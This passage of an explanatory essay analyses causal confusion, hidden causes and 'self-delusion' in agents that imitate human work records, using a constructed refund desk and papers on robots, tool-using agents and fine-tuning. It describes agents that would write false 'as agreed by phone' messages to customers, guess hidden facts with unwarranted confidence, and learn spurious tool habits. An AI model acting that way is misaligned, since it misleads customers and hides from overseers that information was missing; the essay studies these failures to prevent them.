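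Their experiments don't settle the question. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and -107.8 on MountainCar against -99.6. But these appear to be the ordinary versions of the tasks, and de Haan and colleagues also found that cloning did well without the previous action. Spencer and colleagues add that they used stronger optimization and different models to repeat experiments in which others had found cloning weak, and got reasonable results.

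In practice, the two accounts differ mainly over whether more demonstrations would help. The original experiments give some support to Spencer and colleagues, because some of the models that saw the previous action caught up after many more demonstrations. Others had not caught up even with the most demonstrations tested, which is consistent with either account.

### Newer robots and language models

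Robot experiments strengthen the case for distribution shift. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places between attempts. To choose the next button, the robot had to track how many it had already pressed. Adding a training objective that pushed the model to extract this count from its history raised its accuracy on unseen expert demonstrations. But when the robot acted on its own, its accuracy about the count fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

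This result suggests that identifying the right variable is not enough, since the decision does depend on the number of presses. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations cover too few of the histories a robot can produce. They propose showing the policy only a few key moments, such as each button press, so that different histories look more alike. Like de Haan's method, this narrows the inputs, but the aim is better coverage.

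Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a shortcut that they say no amount of data removes. A small module learns to correct a large robot model from moments when a human operator takes over. It is trained to predict the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the module also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and then it has to learn the whole task itself. In a simulated placement task, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the module lowered this to 40.0% when the module received the large model's action and raised it to 95.0% when it did not.

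They call this causal confusion and consider the hazard unsolved, whichever name is used. The example arguably also fits the account given by Spencer and colleagues. The cancellation itself is harmless, and the problem is that a small module with few corrections to learn from cannot master the whole task.

Others use the term more loosely. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues added de Haan's trial runs to ACT, a robot policy that predicts a sequence of actions at a time. They trained a simulated robot to pass a red cube from one arm to the other while six other cubes lay in fixed positions, then removed those six. ACT's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, while their version, Causal-ACT, fell from 96% to 82%. Causal-ACT doesn't need inputs that each represent one thing.

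But the experiment shows a failure to cope with a changed scene, which is a broader problem than causal confusion. A cube that never moves gives no information about the next action and is not a by-product of any action. ACT reached 91% when its demonstrations included varying numbers of extra cubes. Causal-ACT also reached 48% with a randomly chosen set of image features, so some of its gain seems to come from training with parts of the image hidden. With 153,600 features, Chen and colleagues could not search every combination.

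*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an example closer to office routine, in which robots packed a fast-food order. Every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one of them first. The robot policies learned this fixed routine as a rule, and when the researchers varied the scene, the policies lost track of which steps were complete.

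Language-model agents can also pick up irrelevant cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 math problems, which benefit from running code. They attached a tag resembling a web-index reference to every factual question. They then intervened on the tag by giving the agent grade-school math problems with and without it. The agent searched the web on 40.1% of problems with the tag and 0.9% without it. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so the habit would have been hard to detect from final answers alone.

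Attaching tags that suggested code to the math problems, however, caused little unnecessary use of code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues link this to the agent learning the search task well but making little progress in math. A penalty for tool calls that another model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the extra searches. The kind of question was visible to the agent throughout, but the agent learned from rewards, not from human decisions, so the experiment is only an analogy for work records.

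Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that language model agents also tend to repeat the pattern of their own earlier responses. Across eight tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with the full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. The copying happens while the agent works, so it need not come from records of human behavior.

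### By-products of decisions in work records

None of these experiments used office records, so applying the idea to such records is an extrapolation. Suppose the refund desk adds a field for promises, which staff fill in before the decision. The approver still grants 95% of requests with a promise and 5% of those without. Her system also has a resolution code for refunds, which she enters after approving. The code appears on 99% of approved tickets and, by mistake, on 1% of refused ones. A developer then trains an agent on the finished tickets.

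The agent would agree with her on 95% of held-out tickets if it relied on the promise, and on 99% if it relied on the code. A well-fitted model will follow the code even when the two conflict, because she approved 84% of the tickets with a code but no promise and only 16% of those with a promise but no code. The code is always blank on new requests, since nobody has decided them yet, so the agent refuses them all and is correct on 65% of them. If the training data had left out the code, the agent would have followed the promises every time.

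More tickets would not fix this, even if they included every combination of promise and code. The brake light is an effect of the driver's previous action, but the code is an effect of the decision the agent is trying to predict. In the records, the approval rate among promised requests with no code stays at 16% however many tickets there are. But if someone blanked the code before she decided, she would still approve 95% of promised requests. P(A | X) and P(A | do(X)) therefore differ, so the reassurance from Spencer and colleagues does not apply.

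Data scientists call this leakage. If the system logs when each field was filled in, they can simply remove whatever people entered after the decision. An export that shows only the final state of each ticket loses that order. For example, a finished ticket with the approver's initials can look the same whether they were entered before or after the decision. If the system assigns an approver in advance, the initials may point to a real influence, because some approvers are stricter than others. But they are a by-product of the decision if the approver signs only the requests she has approved.

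An escalation tag is closer to the brake light. Suppose an engineer escalates a ticket on Monday because a customer's system is down. On Tuesday the tag is still there, but a colleague gives the ticket priority because the system is still down. An agent could learn to give priority to tagged tickets and then neglect a new outage that nobody has tagged. Deleting the tag might be a mistake, though, because in practice the colleague may have relied on it. To find out, the company could show her similar tickets with and without the tag and ask what she would do. De Haan and colleagues propose this kind of expert query.

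## Hidden causes: when the human knew something the learner cannot see

A hidden cause is a factor that the human decision-maker saw and used but the learner cannot see, such as a phone call that the ticket doesn't mention. A company can show an engineer similar tickets with and without an escalation tag, because the tag is a field on the ticket, but it can't do the same with a call it doesn't know about. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden causes from confounding noise, which is an unrecorded disturbance, unknown to the human, that affects both the recorded situation and the action.

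### Festivals and fuel costs

Their example is an agent that learns to set ticket prices from an airline's past prices. The airline's staff choose a profit margin, and they know about seasonal patterns and upcoming events that are missing from the data. These are hidden causes. The final price also moves with operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set the margin and which are missing from the data too. The costs are confounding noise. In symbols, the recorded action at time t is

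a_t = π(s_t, u_t) + ε_t

where π is the staff's policy, s_t is the recorded situation, u_t is the hidden cause and ε_t is the noise, which averages zero.

A cloned policy that cannot see whether a week has a festival can at best charge an average of the festival and non-festival prices, which is too low in festival weeks and too high in other weeks. It will also rely on any recorded stand-in for the festival, as the refund agent relies on tier.

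Confounding noise can make the clone learn a rule that nobody followed. Suppose an airline's staff raise the margin by $1 whenever recorded profit falls by $1. Higher costs reduce recorded profit, and the airline also passes them on in the price. When profit is low, prices therefore tend to be higher than the staff's rule alone would produce. If costs account for half the variation in profit, the clone learns to raise the price by $1.50 for every $1 drop in profit. The airline then adds its costs to the clone's price, so customers pay for part of them twice.

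A refund desk can also have confounding noise. Suppose premium and standard customers make equal numbers of requests, and the approver grants half of each. Without her knowledge, a software fault resets one ticket in five to the default values "standard" and "refused". The records then show approval rates of 50% for premium customers and 33% for standard ones, although she treats them alike.

The two problems call for opposite remedies, since a good agent would recover the hidden cause but filter out the noise.

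### Two offices with the same tickets

The refund desk's hidden cause is the salesperson's promise, and no number of tickets will reveal it. The argument has four premises:

1. The tickets record only the customer's tier and the decision.
2. Two different offices can produce the same tickets, as the two refund desks compared earlier do. In the first, approvers follow the promises. In the second, they ignore promises and approve 59% of premium and 14% of standard requests at random.
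3. What a learning procedure produces depends only on what goes into it. If it gets the same tickets from both offices, it produces the same agent for both, apart from any chance element in the training.
4. The right answers differ. In the first office, adding a promise to a request raises its chance of approval from 5% to 95%. In the second, it changes nothing.

It follows that no procedure can get both offices right from the tickets alone.

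An agent that approves 59% of premium requests and 14% of standard requests at random reproduces the second office's behavior perfectly. In the first office, its decisions would match the promises 65.3% of the time, barely more often than if it refused every request.

One could challenge the second premise by pointing out that real promises may come in bursts, for instance at the end of a quarter, and random approvals would not. But then a third office, whose approvers have generous weeks for no particular reason, would fit the tickets equally well. The third premise leaves out background knowledge. A language model has read a great deal about salespeople and could sensibly bet that approvers are not rolling dice. It would be relying on something other than the tickets, though, and winning the bet would not tell it which customers had a promise. The first premise is the easiest for a company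 to change, because it can add a field or ask the approver. (A similar impossibility result exists for detecting whether human decisions drew on unrecorded information at all.)

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, prove a general version. Their example uses drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also watches. They simplify this to a model in which every variable is 0 or 1. In that model, the driver always acts correctly, but a clone that exactly reproduces the recorded behavior is right half the time.

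### When a hidden cause does no harm

Zhang and colleagues call a task imitable if the records and a causal graph are enough to find a policy that does as well as the human. More exactly, the policy π must satisfy

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every world that fits the graph. Here y is the outcome that matters, which may itself be unrecorded, and do(π) means letting π make the decisions in place of the human.

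They also give a test, the π-backdoor criterion. Take the causal graph and delete every arrow that leaves the decision X. The decision now affects nothing, so any remaining association between X and the outcome Y must come from elsewhere, such as a shared cause. Then look for a set Z of recorded variables, available when the decision is made, that accounts for all of this association. The condition is written

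(X ⊥ Y | Z) in the graph without X's outgoing arrows

and means that once Z is known, X gives no further information about Y. If such a set exists, cloning the human on Z alone will match the human's performance. If none exists, no policy can be guaranteed to match it.

At the refund desk, let Y be whether customers get the refunds they were promised. The promise influences both the decision and this outcome, and tier doesn't account for the link between them, so the task is not imitable. Now let Y be the total refund bill, and suppose that refund amounts depend on tier but not on promises. Tier then accounts for the whole link between the decision and the bill, so the task is imitable. An agent that randomly approves 59% of premium requests and 14% of standard requests will, on average, produce the same total bill as the approver, but it will pay many of the wrong customers, and a manager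 who checks only the total won't notice.

A hidden cause can also be harmless when the records contain what caused it. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns that a camera-only system can't hear. In their model, the positions of the surrounding cars fully determine whether a horn sounds. A learner with cameras on all sides can therefore match the driver, but without the side camera its success drops to 50%. Similarly, if salespeople promised refunds after every outage longer than four hours and at no other time, an outage log would be as useful as a record of the calls.

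Some tasks that fail the test are still imitable when the learner also uses the frequencies in the records. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the expert succeeds 82% of the time, and so does an agent that takes the same action in every case. As with the refund bill, the agent matches the expert's overall results but not the individual decisions.

### Several decisions in a row

Office cases often involve several decisions, and Kumor and colleagues extend the criterion to sequences. A constructed support desk shows how it works. A caller describes a fault, and nobody records how severe it sounded. A clerk sets a priority based on the call, which determines the queue. An automatic diagnosis then arrives. A specialist chooses a remedy by looking only at the queue, and the outcome depends on the remedy and on the diagnosis, which determines the spare parts sent. The causal graph has two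 chains:

- severity (hidden) → priority → queue → remedy → outcome
- severity (hidden) → diagnosis → outcome

An agent that takes over both decisions can't match the clerk's priorities, because it didn't hear the call. It can still match the outcomes if it chooses remedies for each diagnosis in the same proportions as the records. The priority then affects only the queue, which no longer affects the outcomes.

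In general, each decision X_i gets its own set Z_i of variables recorded before it. Let G_i be the graph in which all later decisions already follow the agent's policy. The sequential π-backdoor criterion requires one of two things for every decision:

- (X_i ⊥ Y | Z_i) in G_i without X_i's outgoing arrows, or
- X_i has no influence on Y in G_i, directly or indirectly.

The remedy meets the first condition with Z = {diagnosis}, and the priority meets the second. Kumor and colleagues prove that the criterion is necessary and sufficient, and give an efficient algorithm for finding the sets. If the diagnosis arrived only after the remedy was chosen, the task would not be imitable.

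The specialist went by the queue, but the agent does best to ignore it, since the queue now reflects the agent's own uninformed priorities. Kumor and colleagues tested a similar graph on 10,000 randomly generated models. Cloning with the variables their method selected gave an average gap of 0.04% from the expert's performance, about the size of the sampling error. The gap was 0.27% with the variables the expert used and 0.26% with every variable available. All three gaps are small, probably because using the wrong variables does serious harm in only a few of the randomly generated models.

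### How an extra field can make an agent worse

An extra input, such as the brake light, can make a learner worse even when the true cause is visible. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a small example in which the cause is hidden. A robot chooses between a sheltered route, which succeeds 75% of the time, and an exposed one, which succeeds only when there is no wind. The wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes succeed equally often. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three. The learner doesn't know which way it is facing, but it has a compass whose reading is flipped when the wind blows.

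| | Agreement with expert in the records | Success, windy 25% of the time | Success, windy 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone that follows the compass | 75.0% | 68.8% | 39.6% |
| Clone that always takes the sheltered route | 66.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The first column follows from the probabilities in the example. The compass helps to predict the expert's choices because it is right in calm weather. But in a wind it usually sends the robot down the exposed route, which then always fails. The clone's choices therefore depend on the wind, although the expert's did not. As a result, the clone with the compass agrees with the expert more often on held-out records but does worse in practice, even before the weather changes.

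The robot's orientation and the wind are unrelated, but both affect the compass reading. Statisticians call a variable with two such causes a collider. Orientation and wind become evidence about each other only once the compass reading is known. At a refund desk, a customer-mood score could be a collider if promises raise it and service outages lower it. An agent that uses the score to infer promises will approve fewer refunds during outages, even if the approver never took outages into account.

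Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation based on highway data. Their learner could also see whether the car to the left was braking, which depended on both the hidden tail light and the weather. They measured the distance between the learner's distribution of outcomes and the expert's, where zero is a perfect match. The distance was 0.0018 without the braking variable and 0.2937 with it.

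A result in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) makes such variables easier to screen out. If any set of variables passes the π-backdoor test, so does the set of all usable recorded variables that directly or indirectly influence the decision or the outcome. An analyst needs to check only that set, which excludes the compass because it influences neither the decision nor the outcome.

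### The maze

For a harder test, Tagor and colleagues built simulated mazes in which a four-legged robot called the "ant" or a humanoid has to reach a goal. The ant's expert knows which way the ant is facing. The learner gets a compass instead, and a hidden wind pushes the robot and distorts the compass reading. In the humanoid's mazes, tremors replace the wind and a vibration sensor replaces the compass. The winds and tremors in the final test differed from those in the demonstrations.

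The researchers ran each of four learning methods twice, once with every recorded variable and once without the misleading sensor. Behavioral cloning (BC) is the most relevant to work records because the other three also practice in the simulator. Causal BC is BC run without that sensor.

| Maze | Average steps in a successful Causal BC run | Expert's success | Causal BC's success | Causal BC relative to expert | Ordinary BC's success |
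|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 318 | 87.6% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 0.0% |
| Ant, large | 683 | 55.9% | 39.8% | 71.2% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 1,356 | 33.8% | 10.4% | 30.8% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 1,477 | 7.0% | 8.0% | 114% | 5.0% |

Leaving out one sensor took learners from failing every time in the ant's mazes to succeeding fairly often. But Causal BC's performance fell from 88.9% to 71.2% to 30.8% of the expert's as the tasks got longer. Tagor and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. The third task also replaces the ant with the humanoid, which is harder to control, so length is not the only explanation. The last row means little, because the expert rarely succeeded and the learners had only 100 attempts.

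Two of the methods that trained in the simulator performed better. Without the compass, Causal IQ-Learn solved the large ant maze 58.9% of the time, slightly more often than the expert. But most offices have no simulator where an agent could practice handling refunds with realistic customers.

Testing under the original winds would not have exposed the problem, because the three practicing methods did about as well there with the compass as without it. The compass was less harmful when the wind distorted it less. At 15% of the full distortion, ordinary BC solved the medium ant maze 47.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for Causal BC, and one of the practicing methods did slightly better with the compass than without it. A distorted compass still provides some information, so whether to drop it depends on how much the distortion is likely to change.

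The maze doesn't pass the sequential π-backdoor test, because the robot's orientation is hidden and affects the expert's moves. The criterion guided the choice of which sensor to drop but did not guarantee a match. The experts were trained programs, not people, and all these experiments use simulated control tasks or artificial data. They show that the methods can work when the assumptions roughly hold, but not how often the assumptions hold in an office.

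### Who draws the graph?

Tagor and colleagues knew their causal graph because they had built the maze. Kumor and colleagues say that anyone using their method has to supply the graph, and they consider this unavoidable when some variables are hidden.

In an office, someone has to know before the analysis starts that salespeople make promises by phone. An analyst who had never heard of the calls would draw a graph in which tier influences the decision and both influence the outcome. Under the criterion, the refund desk would then count as imitable from tier alone. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the tickets, because they fit this graph as well as the true one.

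Interviews like those at Microsoft are the obvious way to get a better graph. The graph only needs to include the fact that calls happen and what they affect, which is much easier to ask for than the content of every call. A company can therefore use the graph to see that its tickets are not enough, even if the graph can't supply what is missing.

The full calculation took more than four hours for a 2,000-step task, so Tagor and colleagues handle long sequences by looking at only a few recent steps at a time. This further assumes that hidden influences fade quickly, as gusts of wind do. But influences on work decisions may last for months, as when a promise made in January decides a refund in November.

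### Instrumental variables

Economists have long dealt with unrecorded disturbances by using an instrumental variable, or instrument. An instrument must meet three conditions:

- It has nothing to do with the hidden disturbance.
- It helps to predict the recorded situation.
- It affects the action only through that situation.

For the airline, last month's profit could serve as an instrument if last month's costs are unrelated to today's. Suppose an extra $1 of profit last month goes with an extra $0.60 of profit today and a price $0.60 lower. Dividing the price cut by today's extra profit gives a $1 cut for every extra $1 of profit, which is the staff's true rule, instead of the biased figure of $1.50.

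Shao and colleagues generalize this by using older history as the instrument. If h_t is the history up to time t and the noise lasts fewer than k steps, they look for a policy that satisfies

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

Among cases with the same older history, the policy's average action should equal the average recorded action. The noise cancels out because it averages zero and is unrelated to events that long ago. The algorithm first learns to predict the recent past from the older past, then trains the policy on those predictions instead of the real recent past, which the noise has contaminated.

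The tests of the new method used simulated airline pricing and three simulated robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches the expert without noise. Plain cloning scored close to 0 on airline pricing. When the noise lasted ten steps, the new method scored 0.62 on pricing and 0.72 with one of the robots.

The user has to specify how long the noise lasts, and the data generally can't confirm that the chosen duration is right. When Shao and colleagues set the duration to six steps instead of ten, the pricing score fell to 0.39, and with one step it fell to 0.07. Overestimating the duration is safer but weakens the instrument. The method also requires noise that adds to the action, as costs add to a price. The software fault at the refund desk doesn't meet this requirement because it replaces the decision with a default.

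Offices sometimes have valid instruments. Suppose the company raffles free premium upgrades among its standard customers. The winners are chosen at random, so promises are equally common among winners and losers, and the approver grants 14% of requests in both groups. If she based her decisions on tier, she would grant 59% of the winners' requests. The raffle stops being a valid instrument if account managers start phoning winners to make promises, because it then affects decisions through promises as well as through tier.

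Even with a perfect instrument, the company would learn only that tier is not the reason, and would not learn about the promises. An agent that stopped using tier and had nothing to replace it with would do best to refuse everyone. Until the promises shift, that would be less accurate than going by tier. Instruments are therefore better for removing confounding noise than for replacing a hidden cause.

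### Inferring the hidden cause from history

The last approach tries to infer the hidden cause from earlier events. As Shao and colleagues explain, Gokul Swamy and colleagues published two papers in 2022 that each address half of the problem. One uses instrumental variables to correct for noise that the expert doesn't know about. The other covers a hidden context that the expert knows and that stays fixed throughout a task. It lets the learner's policy depend on the whole history so that the learner can infer the context.

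Shao and colleagues combine history and instruments, and their airline test suggests that both are needed. Cloning with history did about as badly as plain cloning, because the noise also contaminated the history. Using instruments without history did better, but clearly worse than the combination. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the combined method lost most of its advantage, because events that far back reveal little about the current season.

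History could help in these tests because the hidden causes changed slowly. For the robots, the hidden cause was a target speed, and Shao and colleagues rescaled the recorded positions so that past movements would reveal it. That is a fair way to test an algorithm, but there is no guarantee that the history in work records will reveal the hidden cause.

Whether history helps at the refund desk depends on the kind of promise the salesperson made. If each promise covers all of a client's future requests, a single past decision is very informative. When the approver has granted a premium client's last request, the chance that the client has such a promise rises from 60% to 97%, and when she has refused it, the chance falls to 7%. An agent that repeated her last decision for each client would match the promises 95% of the time, as often as she does.

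If each promise is made in a one-off phone call about a single request, earlier tickets show how often a client gets promises but not whether this request has one. If every premium request has the same 60% chance of a promise, the agent is right 60% of the time. A longer client history or a better sequence model can't change that, because the earlier records contain no information about the call.

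Standing arrangements are common enough in business that history is worth including. But the calculation assumes that the approver made the last decision. If the agent made it, the decision adds no information about the promise beyond what the agent already had, so treating it as evidence would be a mistake.

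## When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

A past decision is evidence of a promise only if whoever made it knew about the promise. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe models that learn from the actions of a well-informed expert, then treat their own later actions as if the expert had taken them. They call the resulting errors self-delusions. Inferring a promise from the approver's own past decisions is sound, and Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, recommends history-dependent policies for that purpose. The inference becomes unreliable when the history also includes the agent's decisions.

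### What an approval says about a promise

Before anyone decides a premium request at the refund desk, the chance that a salesperson has promised a refund is 60%. If the approver grants the request, the chance rises to

P(promise | approve) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.57 / 0.59 ≈ 97%

Her approval is strong evidence because she had heard about any promise. The agent has not, so it approves premium requests at some rate q whether or not there was a promise:

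P(promise | do(approve)) = 0.60q / (0.60q + 0.40q) = 60%

The q cancels, so the chance stays at 60% however often the agent approves. The same calculation covers the other cases:

| Request and decision | Chance of a promise if the approver decided | Chance of a promise if the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| Premium, approved | 97% | 60% |
| Premium, refused | 7% | 60% |
| Standard, approved | 68% | 10% |
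| Standard, refused | 0.6% | 10% |

All the training tickets come from the approver, so a model that predicts the rest of a ticket from its beginning will follow the middle column. Suppose she also sends each customer a message after deciding, and writes "as agreed by phone" whenever she grants a promised refund. The phrase appears on 97% of approved premium tickets and is always true. An agent that copies the pattern will put the phrase in 97% of its messages approving premium requests, and 40% of the messages with the phrase will refer to a promise nobody made.

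The error can then lead to others. In the training tickets, the phrase never appears without a promise, so once the agent has written it, the model will make later predictions as if a promise had certainly been made. If promised refunds also come with a waived return fee, the agent will probably waive the fee.

### Boxes and slot machines

Ortega and colleagues use a simpler example, with a prize in one box and a frog in the other. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so every opened box in the model's training data contains a prize. When the model makes the choice itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, though the real chance is one half.

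Experience can take a long time to correct this, as the second example shows. The best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best, but is a little erratic, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose an agent doesn't know which machine is best and tries one without winning. The loss should divide the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, by three (0.75/0.25). But if the agent counts its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1), so each loss doubles them. After one loss, the agent's estimate of the chance that this machine is the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%.

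Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. Two of the three agents that conditioned on their own choices settled on a wrong machine, and one of them played it 19 times out of 20. All three agents that treated their choices as interventions ended up on the best machine. Three runs per method are weak evidence alone, but the results are consistent with the arithmetic.

### The proposed correction

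The remedy is to choose each new action from

P(next action | do(past actions), past observations)

so that the agent's past actions count as interventions, while anything from outside, such as a customer's reply, counts as ordinary evidence. The agent can still learn from the effects of what it does.

To train a model to do this, Ortega and colleagues propose what they call counterfactual teaching:

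1. An expert sees the hidden fact, and the agent does not.
2. The agent predicts what the expert would do, and draws its own action from that prediction.
3. The expert reveals what she would have done. The agent's loss depends on the probability it gave to her action.
4. The case continues from the agent's action, and the expert's answer is discarded.

At the refund desk, the agent would approve a batch of premium requests, and the approver would write the message she would send on each ticket. She would write "as agreed by phone" on 60% of the tickets, so the model would learn a rate of 60% instead of 97%.

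DAgger collects expert answers in much the same way, but its advantage over plain cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. By contrast, Ortega and colleagues argue that the bias from a hidden cause remains no matter how good the model is or how much data it has.

A company with only old tickets cannot use counterfactual teaching. If the agent refuses a request that the approver granted, the rest of that ticket no longer fits the agent's decision. Borrowing the ending from a refused ticket doesn't help, because that customer probably had no promise from a salesperson. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recorded demonstrations alone an open problem, and they thought solving it would require assumptions about the hidden factor. At the refund desk, a reasonable estimate of how often salespeople make promises would be enough.

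Even the corrected agent would mislead customers. It would write "as agreed by phone" on a random 60% of approved premium requests, and 40% of those messages would still be false. As Ortega and colleagues explain, sampling actions this way amounts to guessing the hidden fact and acting as the expert would if the guess were right. That makes sense with slot machines, where the agent loses one play on a wrong guess and learns from it. When writing to customers, the agent needs a third option, such as not mentioning the call or asking the sales team.

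### Copying confidence along with the answer

Leo Gao made a similar point about guessing in the 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. When a human demonstrator has information the model lacks, a model that imitates the human guesses it, then acts as confidently as if it had observed the fact. The model also copies how often the human asks questions. The approver rarely asks the sales team about calls because she has already heard about them, so an agent trained on her behavior would rarely ask either. Gao considers the worst part to be that the developer gets no sign that information was missing.

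Gao thought this was already happening in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2024, two groups tested related ideas with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In these experiments, the hidden information is factual knowledge the model lacks.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions, such as where a place is, using different mixtures of known and unknown facts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly over many attempts with different prompts. They then tested the model on other questions. It learned unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early. As it learned more of them, its test accuracy fell roughly in proportion. After training only on unknown facts, accuracy was 37.5% at the best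 stopping point and 25.8% once the model had learned them all.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" helped. With a half-and-half mixture and early stopping, the original model answered every question and got 43.0% right, while the relabeled version answered 58.7% and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, and correct answers from 43% to 36%.

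Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested more directly what a model does when it doesn't know the answer in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to all the unfamiliar training questions were B or C, and that model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved toward an even split between B and C. It had learned which answers usually go with questions it can't answer, much as the refund agent learns which message usually goes with an approved premium ticket.

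In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model with unfamiliar trivia questions labeled "I don't know", and it gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the replies no longer depended on familiarity. Training a model to express doubt therefore requires knowing which questions warrant it.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

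Later work has complicated the explanation. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the damage with newer models. As a model learned new facts, its accuracy on facts it had already learned fell by about 15 percentage points. The paper then compared several explanations, including that the model learns to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge.

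Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After a million new facts, the realistic names had cut accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. A general habit of answering should have done similar damage in both cases, because both kinds of name were equally unknown to the model. The researchers conclude that the main cause is interference between facts with similar names. Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier predictions reduced the original accuracy loss from about 15 points to 2.

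This weakens the 2024 accuracy losses as evidence for Gao's argument. It doesn't refute the argument, though, because Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly. Gao's argument is about facts the model never had, as in the refund example. The results from Kang and colleagues are more relevant to those facts.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, extended the test to longer answers. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen 3 4B on answers whose factual claims were all known to the model, all unknown, or half and half. When these versions wrote biographies, evidence supported 51.8% of claims after training on known claims and 39.1% after training on unknown ones. The half-and-half version did no better than the unknown one, at 39.5%. The version trained on known claims was also much more cautious, declining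 to write 214 of 500 biographies, compared with 4 for the version trained on unknown claims.

Models can also learn caution in later stages of training. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of OLMo 3, an open model, on the same biographies. The model declined 9 of them after ordinary fine-tuning and 229 after further training with preferences and rewards, while the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8%.

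*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the remaining guessing to how developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the model's score. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero.

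### Feedback, tools and rewards for admitting ignorance

An agent in use gets more outside information than a model answering trivia from memory, such as replies from customers. Suppose that 5% of customers with a promise, and 50% of those without one, write back that they weren't expecting the refund. After such a reply about a premium request, the correct chance of a promise is 13%. If the model has counted its own approval as evidence, its estimate is still 74%. Replies help, but the agent needs more of them, and many customers won't question an unexpected refund.

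Tools can help more, because an agent that can look up a complete list of promises can see the cause that was hidden. Ortega and colleagues show that conditioning on an action and intervening on it then give the same prediction, so the self-delusion disappears. They also expect it to be negligible when other observations reveal nearly as much, as when most customers mention the promise in their requests. But an agent that imitates the approver may not use the tool, because she had no need to look up promises. Kalai and colleagues point out that scoring answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

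Rewarding the agent for admitting ignorance should help if whoever assigns the rewards knows the truth. Under the 90% rule, claiming a promise that is 60% likely loses three points on average, so the agent would learn to leave it out. Trivia questions come with an answer key, but at the refund desk someone would have to find out which customers had promises. A company that scored messages against old tickets would reward false claims, because the approver wrote "as agreed by phone" on 97% of the approved premium tickets.

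A confidence threshold alone may not prevent the error either. If the agent estimates its confidence after approving the request, and counts the approval as evidence, it gets 97% and passes the 90% threshold. Kalai and colleagues judge an answer only by the prompt and the response, so their analysis doesn't cover this kind of case. They give the example of a question about phones that the user meant to be about landlines, and suggest extending the theory to such hidden context.

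### From factual questions to work records

The experiments show that fine-tuning can change how a model answers factual questions when it lacks the relevant knowledge, and that better labels or rewards can make it more cautious. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier studies mostly had models answer questions from memory. Becker and colleagues covered longer answers but not multi-turn conversations or tool use, both of which are common in office work. They and the other groups also fine-tuned models much smaller than today's leading ones.

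None of these experiments trained an agent on tickets and checked whether it invented phone calls. The closest case from real work records is the Purdue support model, which copied a staff member's claim to have granted access, but such copying doesn't show that a model updates its estimate of a hidden fact after acting.

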